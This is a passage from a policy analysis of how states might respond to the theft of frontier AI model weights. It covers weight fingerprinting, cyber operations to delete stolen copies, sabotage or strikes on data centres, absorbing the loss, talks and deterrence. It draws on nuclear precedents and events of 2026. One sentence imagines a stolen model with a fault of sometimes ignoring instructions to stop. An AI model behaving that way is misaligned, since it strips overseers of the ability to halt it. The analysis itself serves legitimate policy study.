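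Other researchers look for fingerprints in the weights themselves. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, argue that existing methods are vulnerable to false claims of ownership or tampering with the weights, or produce too many false positives. They derive a fingerprint from mathematical properties of the weights that survive quantization, further training and the removal of some weights. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) uses a simpler measure, how widely the weights vary in different parts of a model. It presents evidence that Pangu Pro MoE, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, may derive from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, though Huawei denied this.

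The researchers could make that comparison because both companies had published their weights. To test a secret model, an intelligence service would have to get its weights from inside the thief's network. Since anyone could download Qwen, even a perfect match would not have shown that Huawei stole anything. If the model was unreleased, a match would show that somebody had taken the weights, but not who. The suspect could also accuse the developer of inventing the test afterwards. Developers should therefore deposit the details of their fingerprints with a trusted outside body before any theft.

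### Who may act

Governments normally carry out operations inside foreign networks, and the legality of each operation under international law depends on disputed rules on sovereignty. In Australia, such operations fall under the government's legal framework and authorisation, according to ASD's *Offensive cyber* page. Rachel Noble, Bradshaw's predecessor, told senators that the agency had a "standing authorisation" to disrupt or destroy infrastructure that foreigners use for cybercrime against Australia. She said that the year's operations numbered "in the tens" and that the targets often found ways to regroup, according to iTnews' *ASD takes cyber offensive to "tens" of targets in the last year*. An attack on another government's laboratory would go well beyond disrupting cybercrime and should require a separate decision by ministers.

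In the United States, the military's Cyber Command would be most likely to act, with intelligence from the NSA. The CIA could carry out a covert operation if the president formally approved it. In 2018 Cyber Command adopted a doctrine called persistent engagement. Its premise is that rivals gain ground through many small intrusions, none serious enough to start a war, so American forces should contest them continuously, including in foreign networks. Congress passed a law that year allowing the military to disrupt active, systematic and ongoing campaigns of cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran.

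Persistent engagement would do more to hinder a thief who is still copying data, or who keeps returning for newer models, than one who already has a complete copy. Its effects can also be brief. In 2020 Cyber Command disrupted TrickBot, a large criminal network of infected computers, but its operators soon rebuilt part of it.

The laboratory that lost the model cannot legally break into the thief's computers itself, a practice known as hacking back. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, has no exception for a victim deleting its own stolen files. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have created a limited one, but neither passed.

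A developer that counterattacks could damage the computers of innocent companies, because thieves often move data through them. Hugging Face did not know who had broken into its systems until OpenAI came forward, and a counterattack before then could have hit the wrong target. A foreign government might also assume that Washington had ordered an American company's attack. A developer could argue that it knows its own files best and could act within hours, while officials might deliberate for weeks. But companies have lawful alternatives. Microsoft fought TrickBot by obtaining a court order against servers in the United States. A developer can also test a publicly available model for its fingerprint and help the government recognise stolen files.

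### What an operation gives away

An agency must have access to the thief's network before it can delete or spoil a model, and using that access is likely to reveal it. In the interview *ASD leads global strike on cyber crooks*, Bradshaw describes one of ASD's longest and most complex operations, in which Australia and its closest intelligence allies collected intelligence from a Russian criminal network before disrupting its servers.

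Officials do not always agree on when to stop monitoring a target and disrupt it. In 2008 the American military shut down an online forum for extremists that the CIA and Saudi intelligence had set up to gather information. The military feared that fighters were using the forum to plan attacks on American troops in Iraq. According to The Washington Post, the operation deprived the CIA of a valuable source and accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas.

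An agency that stays hidden in a thief's network could learn how many copies exist, who uses the model and what smaller models they have trained with it. If the thief were searching for software flaws, the agency could warn the companies whose products were at risk. Once the agency starts deleting files, the thief will look for the intruder and move its remaining copies offline. In the ten-copy example, the agency would be giving up most of that intelligence for a 35 per cent chance of erasing every copy.

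Deleting a stolen model is usually not worthwhile against a state with good backups. Quiet surveillance is the better choice, although the state may mistake it for preparation for an attack if it finds the intruder. Deletion makes more sense against a gang that probably has only a few copies and is about to sell or publish them. It could also be justified against a state that was about to use the model in a serious attack, because even a few days' delay would give the intended victims time to protect themselves.

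## Would a state sabotage or bomb the data centres running a stolen model?

A thief can copy a model's weights any number of times but still needs chips to run them. Large AI data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide, so a government that could not delete the stolen file might attack the hardware instead, by secret sabotage or with missiles. *America's Endangered AI* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, urges Washington to declare large-scale AI theft a strategic attack that could bring penalties up to "disruption of adversaries' infrastructure". It proposes cyber operations rather than bombing, and only if sanctions and prosecutions are not enough.

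### Running the model or training its successor

One copy of a two-terabyte model could run on 30 or so H200 chips. Including cooling, they would draw roughly 60 kilowatts, about as much as 50 American homes use.

Training a better model takes far more hardware. Suppose the next model needs 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, roughly the scale of the largest training runs of 2025. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. To finish in 100 days, the developer would need this many chips:

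5 × 10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 × 100) ≈ 145,000

That is nearly 5,000 times as many chips as one copy of the stolen model needs, and they would draw about 290 megawatts.

The table starts from 750,000 restricted Nvidia chips in China, the number implied by SemiAnalysis' estimate. It treats them all as H200s, leaves out China's own chips and assumes the thief can use every chip that survives an attack.

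| Share of chips destroyed | Chips left | Copies they could run | Time to train a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 750,000 | 25,000 | 19 days |
| 90% | 75,000 | 2,500 | About 6 months |
| 99% | 7,500 | 250 | More than 5 years |

Even if an attacker destroyed 99 per cent of the chips, a military unit could still use 250 copies of the model to search American software for flaws. Training would suffer much more, probably more than the table suggests, because scattered chips work poorly together and researchers need to run many experiments before the final training run. An attack on data centres therefore makes some sense against a thief using the model to build a stronger one, but almost none against a thief who only wants to break into networks.

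Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that rivals can probably see and sabotage one another's AI projects today because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips. That could change if developers learned to train strong models with far fewer chips, because there would be no large cluster to attack.

### How many sites, and for how long?

Suppose 20 large data centres hold 90 per cent of those 750,000 chips, and 150 small ones hold 500 each. Destroying the 20 large sites would leave 75,000 chips. To reduce that to 7,500, the attacker would also have to destroy 135 of the small sites, or 155 sites in all. Each remaining small site could run 16 copies of the stolen model. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without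 using nuclear weapons.

The attacker would also have to keep the thief short of chips while the thief bought new ones. If a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year and a strike destroys 90 per cent of it without slowing new supplies, the stock after *t* years, as a multiple of its size before the strike, is 2ᵗ − 0.9. The stock returns to its old size in about 11 months, and after two years it is only about four months behind where it would have been without the strike.

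Export restrictions would make the damage last longer, since China could not simply order replacements from Nvidia. Bombing chip factories would also prolong it, but would widen the war, perhaps to Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Without either measure, a single round of strikes would delay China by months, and the attacker would have to keep bombing to extend the delay.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

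Governments have attacked rivals' nuclear programmes several times, through air strikes and covert operations, and the results are the best available evidence of how a determined state responds to such attacks.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start operating. The reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material in secret, because French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's nuclear work had been drifting before the raid, and that Saddam Hussein set up a secret weapons programme after it. According to the political scientist Dan Reiter, the staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000. Supporters of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, but it may have been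 only a few years from one when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. On this evidence, the raid removed one route to a bomb and made Iraq try much harder on another.

Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant without an air raid. The United States and Israel have never officially admitted creating it. Iran replaced about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials thought the attack had set Iran back 18 months to two years, though some outside experts doubted that it was so long. In a 2013 RUSI Journal article, Ivanka Barzashka found that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown during the period of the attack, and argued that the discovery of Stuxnet helped Iran by showing its engineers where they were vulnerable.

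In April 2021 an explosion cut off power at Natanz, and Iran blamed Israel. Within a week Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far closer to weapons grade than its previous limit of 20 per cent. The explosion damaged the plant but also gave Iran an occasion to take a step it had held back from.

Estimates of how long the strikes of June 2025 delayed Iran's nuclear programme differ even more. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed several nuclear scientists, and on 22 June American bombers hit the three main sites. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, but the Pentagon later said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. Iran suspended cooperation with his inspectors, who lost track of more than 400 kilograms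 of uranium already enriched to 60 per cent. Eight months later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, partly over the same programme.

That uranium resembles stolen weights in that it was the most valuable product of years of work and was small enough to move by truck before or after the bombing. Weights are a harder target, because whoever holds them can copy them as well as move them.

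Some states do not rebuild after an attack. Israel bombed a reactor in eastern Syria in September 2007, and Syria is not known to have started another. But Syria had relied on North Korean help and had few nuclear engineers of its own. China designs its own chips, builds its own data centres and has thousands of AI researchers, so it would be much more likely to respond as Iraq and Iran did.

### The Gulf data centres

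The Intercept described Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf facilities in March 2026 as the first deliberate military attack on private companies' data centres. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) recounts that the strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power supply, and that fire suppression systems then soaked some of the equipment. Amazon expected a prolonged recovery because the damage was physical, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

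The attacks of 1 March forced the facilities offline and disrupted banking and payments (Kahn, 2026). Two days later, Amazon had fully restored three services, but more than a dozen others were still disrupted (Moho Amer, *Drone Strikes Hit 3 AWS Infrastructure in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Some disruption continued on 11 March. On 24 March, Amazon said that drone attacks had disrupted its service in Bahrain and that the problem was continuing, but it did not specify the location or any damage (Arab News, *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026). A few drones therefore disrupted services for at least ten days, and possibly for more than three weeks.

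Cloud companies normally protect customers by running their work in more than one building. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that this failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. Such attacks can cause an outage, but they are less likely to stop a particular program. Amazon was soon helping customers move to its servers in other parts of the world, and a laboratory running a stolen model could move in the same way, with much less to transfer than a bank.

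Iran may not have hurt the American military at all. Just Security notes that the Pentagon requires its cloud contractors to keep military data inside the United States, unless it is on a military site or an official has authorised an exception. An attacker looking for a stolen model would also struggle to find the right target, since one data centre looks much like another. It would need a source inside the laboratory, or access to its network, to know which building to hit.

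### When would a state attack first?

A state launches a preventive attack to keep a rival from becoming stronger later, rather than to stop an imminent attack. Most research on preventive attacks over AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of a preventive war to be low in absolute terms. But they think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. Theft could put its victim in that position. If China stole a copy of the world's only AGI from an American laboratory, the US government would know what the stolen system could do, because an American company had built it. That would remove a common reason to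 hesitate, which is doubt about how far the rival has got. But bombing data centres would not restore the monopoly, because China would still have the file.

How leaders would act depends heavily on what they believe about AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises on how the US government might respond to AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first called for a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, then the reasons for racing to build it are also reasons for a rival to fight.

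Clark (2025) writes in *Import AI 430* that advisers who tell government leaders how powerful AI may become help them prepare, but may also make them readier to strike. Chinese leaders may be less tempted to strike at present. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence.

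Past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest some further conditions. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) studied attacks that governments carried out or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, a country they had already fought, one that was highly autocratic, or one whose foreign policy was very different from their own. All three conditions apply to some extent to the United States and China, though the two have not fought since the Korean War.

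In 1963 and 1964 the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb, but decided against it. China tested its first weapon in October 1964.

American analysts have begun to discuss the option again. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security, recommends that Washington rehearse a crisis in which China is close to AGI, to work out what would justify American action and what form it could take. At an online event that September, Stokes discussed measures ranging from diplomacy to physical strikes on Chinese data centres. He is concerned with AGI that China builds itself, not with a stolen American model. His report also advises Washington to prepare to steal the technology if China develops AGI first, and such a theft could make American data centres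 the targets.

### Civilians, nuclear weapons and other people's territory

Commercial data centres serve many customers at once, so an attack on one running a stolen model could also stop payments, hospital systems and other civilian services, which would raise legal difficulties. The Gulf outages are a mild example, because the attacker hit three sites and strikes would have to hit far more to seriously slow China's AI research.

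China has about 600 nuclear warheads. According to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Stokes himself accepts that strikes could drag the two countries into full-scale war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, called it reckless to risk war between nuclear powers because a data centre might be used for AGI. Hu Xijin, former editor of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, wrote that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases, data centres and targets in the United States itself. Hu does not speak for the government and said he wanted to deter a war. Still, it is hard to imagine a Chinese government doing nothing after American missiles hit its territory. The Modern War Institute at West Point expects that being on home territory will protect American and Chinese data centres from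 all but the most aggressive strategic attacks.

These dangers seem far out of proportion to a theft. A government might accept them if it had strong evidence that the stolen model would be used in a catastrophic attack, but it would then be striking to prevent the attack rather than to respond to the theft. If the two countries were already at war, bombing a data centre would add less risk, and it could be worth the effort if the cluster served the enemy's army.

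A laboratory that ran the copy abroad would be outside China's protection, but attacking it there would mean attacking a country that had no part in the theft and might well be friendly. Brookings observes that American companies are placing more of their infrastructure overseas, including in the Gulf, where President Trump agreed in May 2025 to the building of frontier AI data centres. A Chinese laboratory could therefore be renting chips in an American-owned data centre. Washington's best move would then be to ask the owner or the host government to cut off the laboratory's access, which would be quicker than any military operation and cause no damage.

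### Is covert disruption safer?

A state could instead disrupt a data centre secretly and deny it. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes' view that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The nuclear cases offer some support. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, and Israel kept officially silent about its 2007 raid on Syria for more than ten years, which made it easier for President Assad to pretend that nothing important had happened. A government can't ignore the bombing of a data centre, but it can choose not to look for someone to blame when an unexplained fault stops its computing for a few weeks.

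But Iran did respond in other ways. American officials linked it to attacks on the websites of American banks from late 2011 and to the wiping of about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, though nobody has shown that Stuxnet was the main motive. Secrecy would also be harder to keep after a model theft. If Washington had just accused China of stealing a model and the data centre running it then failed, Beijing would probably blame Washington without waiting for an investigation.

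The effects would usually be brief as well. Developers save their progress regularly during training, so a two-week interruption to a 100-day run would delay the thief by about two weeks. The laboratory would repair the fault, look for the intruder and guard its other sites more carefully, which would make a second attempt harder. To cause longer delays, a saboteur would have to do lasting physical damage or strike many sites at once, and either would look less like an accident and more like an act of war. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world where states hold back one another's AI by threatening sabotage.

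Covert disruption could be worth its risks only if the thief is using the stolen model to speed up its own research, most of that work depends on one or two large clusters, few civilians rely on those clusters, and a delay of weeks would matter. Even then, the agency would probably lose the ability to keep watching the thief, as it would if it deleted the file.

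## When might a state accept the loss and try to outrun the thief?

A government that doubts it can delete the stolen copy and does not want to risk a war over it can leave the thief alone and concentrate on staying ahead. In this response, called absorption here, the government does not retaliate openly. It makes its laboratories tighten their security, quietly warns the people most at risk and helps its developers build better models sooner. The theft need not stay secret, and a listed company might have to announce it anyway.

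Accepting the loss is a decision, although outsiders may mistake it for indecision. A government that has made this decision should be able to name the official in charge, the date by which the laboratory must repair its network, and the events that would still lead the government to retaliate, such as publication of the weights.

Recent American practice is harder to classify. In December 2025 the Trump administration paused plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon, the hacking campaign against American telephone networks, because officials feared that sanctions would endanger a trade deal. The campaign may have exposed nearly every American's phone data. By the following May the administration had still not mounted a proportionate response, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*. Officials also had a reason for holding off on adding DeepSeek and other firms to the Entity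 List. But a pause with no stated end could mean either that they had accepted the loss or that they had postponed the dispute. The Obama administration came closer to absorption in 2015, when it responded to the personnel data breach mainly by making repairs.

### Why a stolen model loses value

The case for accepting the loss is that AI models become outdated quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Six months of progress at that rate is about seven points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released the following June.

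Suppose a thief whose own models are six months behind steals the victim's best model. Both sides keep improving their own models by 14 points a year, and the thief can run the copy but cannot build on it. The scores in this table are illustrative.

| Months after the theft | Victim's best model | Thief's own best model | Stolen copy | What the copy adds for the thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 153 | 160 | 7 points |
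| 3 | 163.5 | 156.5 | 160 | 3.5 points |
| 6 | 167 | 160 | 160 | Nothing |
| 12 | 174 | 167 | 160 | Nothing |

The thief gains 7 points at once but loses the whole benefit within six months, by which time the victim has regained its old lead. If the victim sped up to 21 points a year, it would be 7 points ahead again after four months. But the copy would still help the thief as much and for as long, because that depends on how fast the thief's own models improve.

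The actual gap in mid-2026 was a little smaller. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index, a level that American models had passed by early March. A thief in Moonshot's position who stole Claude Fable 5 would have gained about 5 points, or between four and five months of progress. These figures are rough, because Epoch AI's margin of error is about 3 points either way for each model. They also leave out unreleased models that developers use internally.

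A larger lead makes a theft much more damaging. If the thief were a year behind, the copy would add 14 points and take a year to lose its value, so it would give twice the help for twice as long. Accepting the loss therefore makes sense when a state's rival is already close behind, and is harder to justify when the stolen model is unreleased and well ahead of anything on sale.

A short-lived loss may also matter less than it seems. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a small lead in AI would let one country dominate others, and think dominance would probably require a lead of many steps. If they are right, losing a few months of a modest lead is unpleasant but bearable. American officials consider the lead more important. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks,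 according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### When the copy keeps its value

The example assumes that the thief cannot build on the copy. But the stolen model might speed up AI research by 50% for whoever runs it. Without the theft, the victim would then advance by 21 points a year and its rival by 14, so a 7-point lead would grow to 14 points in a year. With the copy, the rival would start level and also advance by 21 points a year, so the victim would not regain its lead without further action. This is the worst case, because it assumes the rival has the comparable chips and know-how it would need to keep pace. Export restrictions that were already limiting the rival's chips would help the victim more than waiting would.

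Some abilities also stay dangerous after better models appear. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software in January can still find it in December unless someone has fixed it. Help with making a biological weapon would stay dangerous too, and there may be no equivalent of a software fix.

A state that accepts the loss can help protect software by giving defenders a model as strong as the stolen one. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a small group of large American firms early access to a frontier model under terms that excluded Chinese and Russian firms. Relative to the excluded firms, those with access roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed from their software. Outside researchers who had been searching these firms' code then reported about half as many vulnerabilities in it, but they moved on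 to code on which the model had not been used.

A thief could do the same, so the victim would have to extend access to its allies and well beyond a few large companies. The study also concludes that defenders' advantage depends on how the two sides compare once attackers have similar models, and a theft would give attackers those models sooner. Lohn told the US-China commission that fixing flaws can also help attackers, who can study a published fix to learn what was wrong, then attack organisations that are slow to install it.

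Absorbing the loss also fails if the thief can steal again. In the example, a thief who came back every six months would be 3.5 points better off on average for as long as the laboratory stayed vulnerable. Faster progress by the victim would only give the thief better models to steal. Banerjee suggests that a thief might get only one chance, because laboratories would tighten their security afterwards, but would not be surprised if it got many. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to bring AI companies to level 4 or 5 on RAND's security scale. The first stolen copy could therefore lose its value before the laboratory has fully repaired its security.

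### The cost of going faster

Faster development leaves less time to make each model safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of models before the next one replaces it. In the example, speeding up from 14 to 21 points a year would shorten the time to gain 7 points from six months to four, so safety researchers would have a third less time at every stage.

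Supporters of racing reply that stronger models help safety research because researchers can study them and also use them to do research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that stronger models help to some extent. But much safety research is meant to detect when a model has become too dangerous to develop or release, and such a warning is of little use to a developer that feels unable to stop.

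A government in a hurry may also let a laboratory train its next model before anyone has found out how the thief got in. Managers under pressure are most likely to postpone stricter staff checks and tighter limits on access to the weights, because these measures slow researchers down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, in which a foreign power obtains a model's weights, setting off a sprint to copy and scale up the system. The pressure it describes is plausible, though the scenario is not evidence of what governments would do.

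Stopping for repairs may set the victim back less than it appears. If the victim gains 14 points a year, a two-month halt would lose it about 2.3 points, compared with the average of 3.5 points that the returning thief would keep gaining. Two months of repairs would not make a laboratory safe from the most capable states, but they might close the route the thief used. If they did, repairing first would be the better choice, and the developer might not have to stop all its research. The case for repairing first is even stronger if the next model could speed up AI research, because its theft would do lasting damage.

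### Using the theft to open talks

The victim could use the theft to start a negotiation instead of trying to outrun the thief. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the choice with a game between two states. In the version they attribute to supporters of racing, each state scores 3 if neither races, 2 if both do, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. Each state then does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a race between both states to 1, because of the added danger, and the score for racing alone to 3, because a decisive lead is doubtful. With these scores, a state gains by racing only if its rival races too.

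Only the order of these scores matters, and someone who feared the dangers less could choose different scores. But the game shows why a theft could be disruptive. The victim may take it as proof that the rival is racing, even though the rival's intelligence service might have stolen the model only because it had the chance. If the victim then races, the rival has a reason to race too. Talks would give each side a chance to find out what the other intends before either commits to racing.

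Washington and Beijing have already agreed on a forum for such talks. After a summit in September 2026, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would begin by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

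It is unclear whether the channel would suit a theft. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes it as a way for either side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, and notes that public statements do not say who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Washington could still use it to tell Beijing that a stolen model had a dangerous fault, such as sometimes ignoring instructions to stop. The warning might prevent an accident, but it would also teach the thief something about the model.

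As with sanctions relief, the victim should ask for promises it can check, such as keeping the weights off the internet. *AI Security Priorities* describes secure hardware that could one day help states verify commitments about who has access to a model and how they deploy it. Such hardware would be more useful for future models than for a copy already on the thief's machines.

Talks also need some pressure behind them. Shortly before President Xi's visit to Washington in 2015, China arrested several hackers on a list the United States had supplied. The Cipher Brief considered the arrests an obvious response to the threat of sanctions, but warned that a few quiet months did not mean China had changed its strategy. In his testimony, Lohn recalled the optimism of that period and said he heard less of it now.

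An American complaint about a stolen model might carry less weight today. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, President Trump said that Xi had raised American cyberattacks on China, and added, "what they do, we do too." CSIS called this a notable public concession. It would make moral outrage over a theft less convincing, but might make it easier to propose limits that bind both countries.

Pressure does not have to end the talks. The Commerce Department issued its rule on renting chips in the same week as the November summit in Shenzhen, yet Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI, AsiaOne reported. Washington could therefore privately offer to negotiate while keeping its existing restrictions.

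### Does silence invite another theft?

The obvious objection to accepting the loss is that a thief who faces no consequences will steal again. In *Weaknesses in U.S. Cybersecurity Deterrence Strategy*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith argues that a government that considers the cyber threat serious must respond concretely once it has decent evidence of who was responsible. Without concrete retaliation, he writes, complaints and vague threats "will only embolden our adversaries". His argument counts as much against a quiet warning without retaliation as against silence.

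But a weak penalty can embolden a thief too. *The Puzzle of the GRU Indictment* (Goldsmith, 2020) asked why the Justice Department praised indictments that "communicate weakness". Maurer and Hinck (2019) describe a continuing dispute over whether charging foreign hackers deters them at all. If the United States responded to the theft of a frontier model by charging a few officers who never leave China, other governments could reasonably conclude that this was the penalty for stealing one. If it said nothing, the thief would at least be unsure whether it had noticed the theft and what it might do later.

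That uncertainty is a modest advantage, and the victim loses it by sending a private warning. The warning should therefore identify what the thief took and name a specific penalty for publishing the weights or stealing again. If the government is not prepared to impose that penalty, it would do better to say nothing to the thief and focus on repairing the laboratory.

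## Can threats of punishment deter model theft, or only better defences?

No response to a theft reliably recovers the stolen copy, so a government would much rather deter the thief. Deterrence means persuading someone that an act isn't worth attempting. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as a locked door does with burglary. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty afterwards, such as prison. The distinction comes from the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who combined deterrence and defence in a single theory in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961).

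Nuclear strategists came to think mainly about punishment, because no defence could stop a nuclear attack. Early writers on cyberspace returned to denial, because victims often could not tell whom to punish. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye argued that both groups had defined deterrence too narrowly, and added two more means of deterrence, entanglement and norms.

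Entanglement means that an attack would damage something the attacker values, even if nobody retaliated. In 2009, for example, the Chinese army urged the government to sell some of its huge dollar holdings to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. China's central bank pointed out that a sale would also cost China a great deal, and the government sided with the bank. Norms work through reputation, because a state that breaks a widely accepted rule loses standing with others if they can tell who broke it.

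Economic ties and taboos currently do little to protect model weights. A Chinese attack on the American power grid would hurt Chinese exporters by making their American customers poorer, but copying a file would not. Nye recommends taboos against attacking certain targets because banning a type of code is hard, and governments could in principle put frontier laboratories off limits. But the 2015 pledge against commercial theft held for only a few years, and at least one former White House official has advised Washington to prepare to steal advanced AI from China. For now, governments have to rely mainly on denial and punishment.

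### When does theft pay?

A state that weighs up a theft rationally will go ahead if

chance of success × value of the model > chance of punishment × penalty + cost of the operation

This is the usual formula from the reference article *Deterrence theory*, with the cost of the operation added. Suppose the model is worth 10 to the thief (in billions of dollars, say), the penalty would cost it 10, the chance of punishment is 30 per cent and the operation costs 0.5. The thief's expected cost is then 0.3 × 10 + 0.5, or 3.5. If it has a 50 per cent chance of success, it expects to gain 5, so the theft is worthwhile. If better security cuts that chance to 30 per cent, it expects to gain only 3, and the theft is no longer worthwhile. The break-even point is a 35 per cent chance of success.

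These estimates have to be the thief's own, because a penalty the thief doesn't expect has no effect on its decision. Nye adds that different parts of a government may see the same risk differently. An intelligence service that would get the credit for a stolen model may care little about sanctions that fall on exporters.

The thief might arrive at a 30 per cent chance of punishment by assuming that the victim has a 75 per cent chance of noticing the theft, an 80 per cent chance of identifying the culprit if it does, and a 50 per cent chance of then punishing the culprit. If the thief came to believe that this last chance was 90 per cent, the overall chance of punishment would rise to 54 per cent and the expected loss from punishment to 5.9. The theft would then no longer be worthwhile, even at a 50 per cent chance of success. A reputation for carrying out threats would therefore deter this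 thief, just as the improvement in security would.

The United States has not been building that reputation. On 21 July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft", by which he meant distillation (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). By mid-October the government had not put any of them on the Entity List over those allegations (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A state planning to steal weights could reasonably think punishment less likely as a result.

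The formula also assumes that the victim punishes failed attempts as readily as successful ones. If it punished only successful thefts, the thief with a 30 per cent chance of success would face an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.3 × 10, or 0.9. Its total expected cost would be 1.4 against an expected gain of 3, so the theft would again be worth attempting. A threat should therefore cover failed attempts too, although a government may find it hard to justify harsh sanctions when the laboratory has lost nothing.

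### Models too valuable to protect with threats

An unreleased model that speeds up AI research might be worth 100 to the thief instead of 10. With a 30 per cent chance of success, the thief would expect to gain 30, so a penalty of 10 would not deter the thief even if punishment were certain. This table shows the penalty needed to make the thief break even, with the same 30 per cent chance of punishment and cost of 0.5.

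| Chance of success | Penalty needed if the model is worth 10 | Penalty needed if it is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 165 |
| 30% | 8.3 | 98 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 32 |
| 5% | None | 15 |

A government can't simply announce a penalty ten times as harsh, because the thief may not believe a threat that would badly hurt the victim too. If visa bans and sanctions on one laboratory amount to a penalty of 10, a penalty of 98 might mean cutting off most trade or bombing data centres. If the thief saw only a 5 per cent chance that the victim would impose a penalty of 100, its expected loss would be 5.5, not much more than the 3.5 it faced under the milder, more believable threat.

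China may have good reason to value American models highly. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, suggests in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans develop AGI first and then make better use of it. Such leaders would have little desire to attack American laboratories, but would presumably make spying on them a priority.

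The victim can also try to make the theft less valuable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict over AI by making the systems behind it more resilient. Resilience is most useful against sabotage, because a laboratory still has its original model after a thief copies it. The nearest equivalent for theft is to develop better models faster than the thief does, so that the copy is useful for less time.

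Mueller also considers rewards, which Snyder included in his broad definition of deterrence. If China could legitimately buy access worth 4, stealing the same model would add only 6. Even with a 50 per cent chance of success, China would expect to gain 3 at a cost of 3.5. But China blocks American AI services at home, and selling access to the most dangerous unreleased models would give away much of what the United States wants to protect.

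### How defence and punishment support each other

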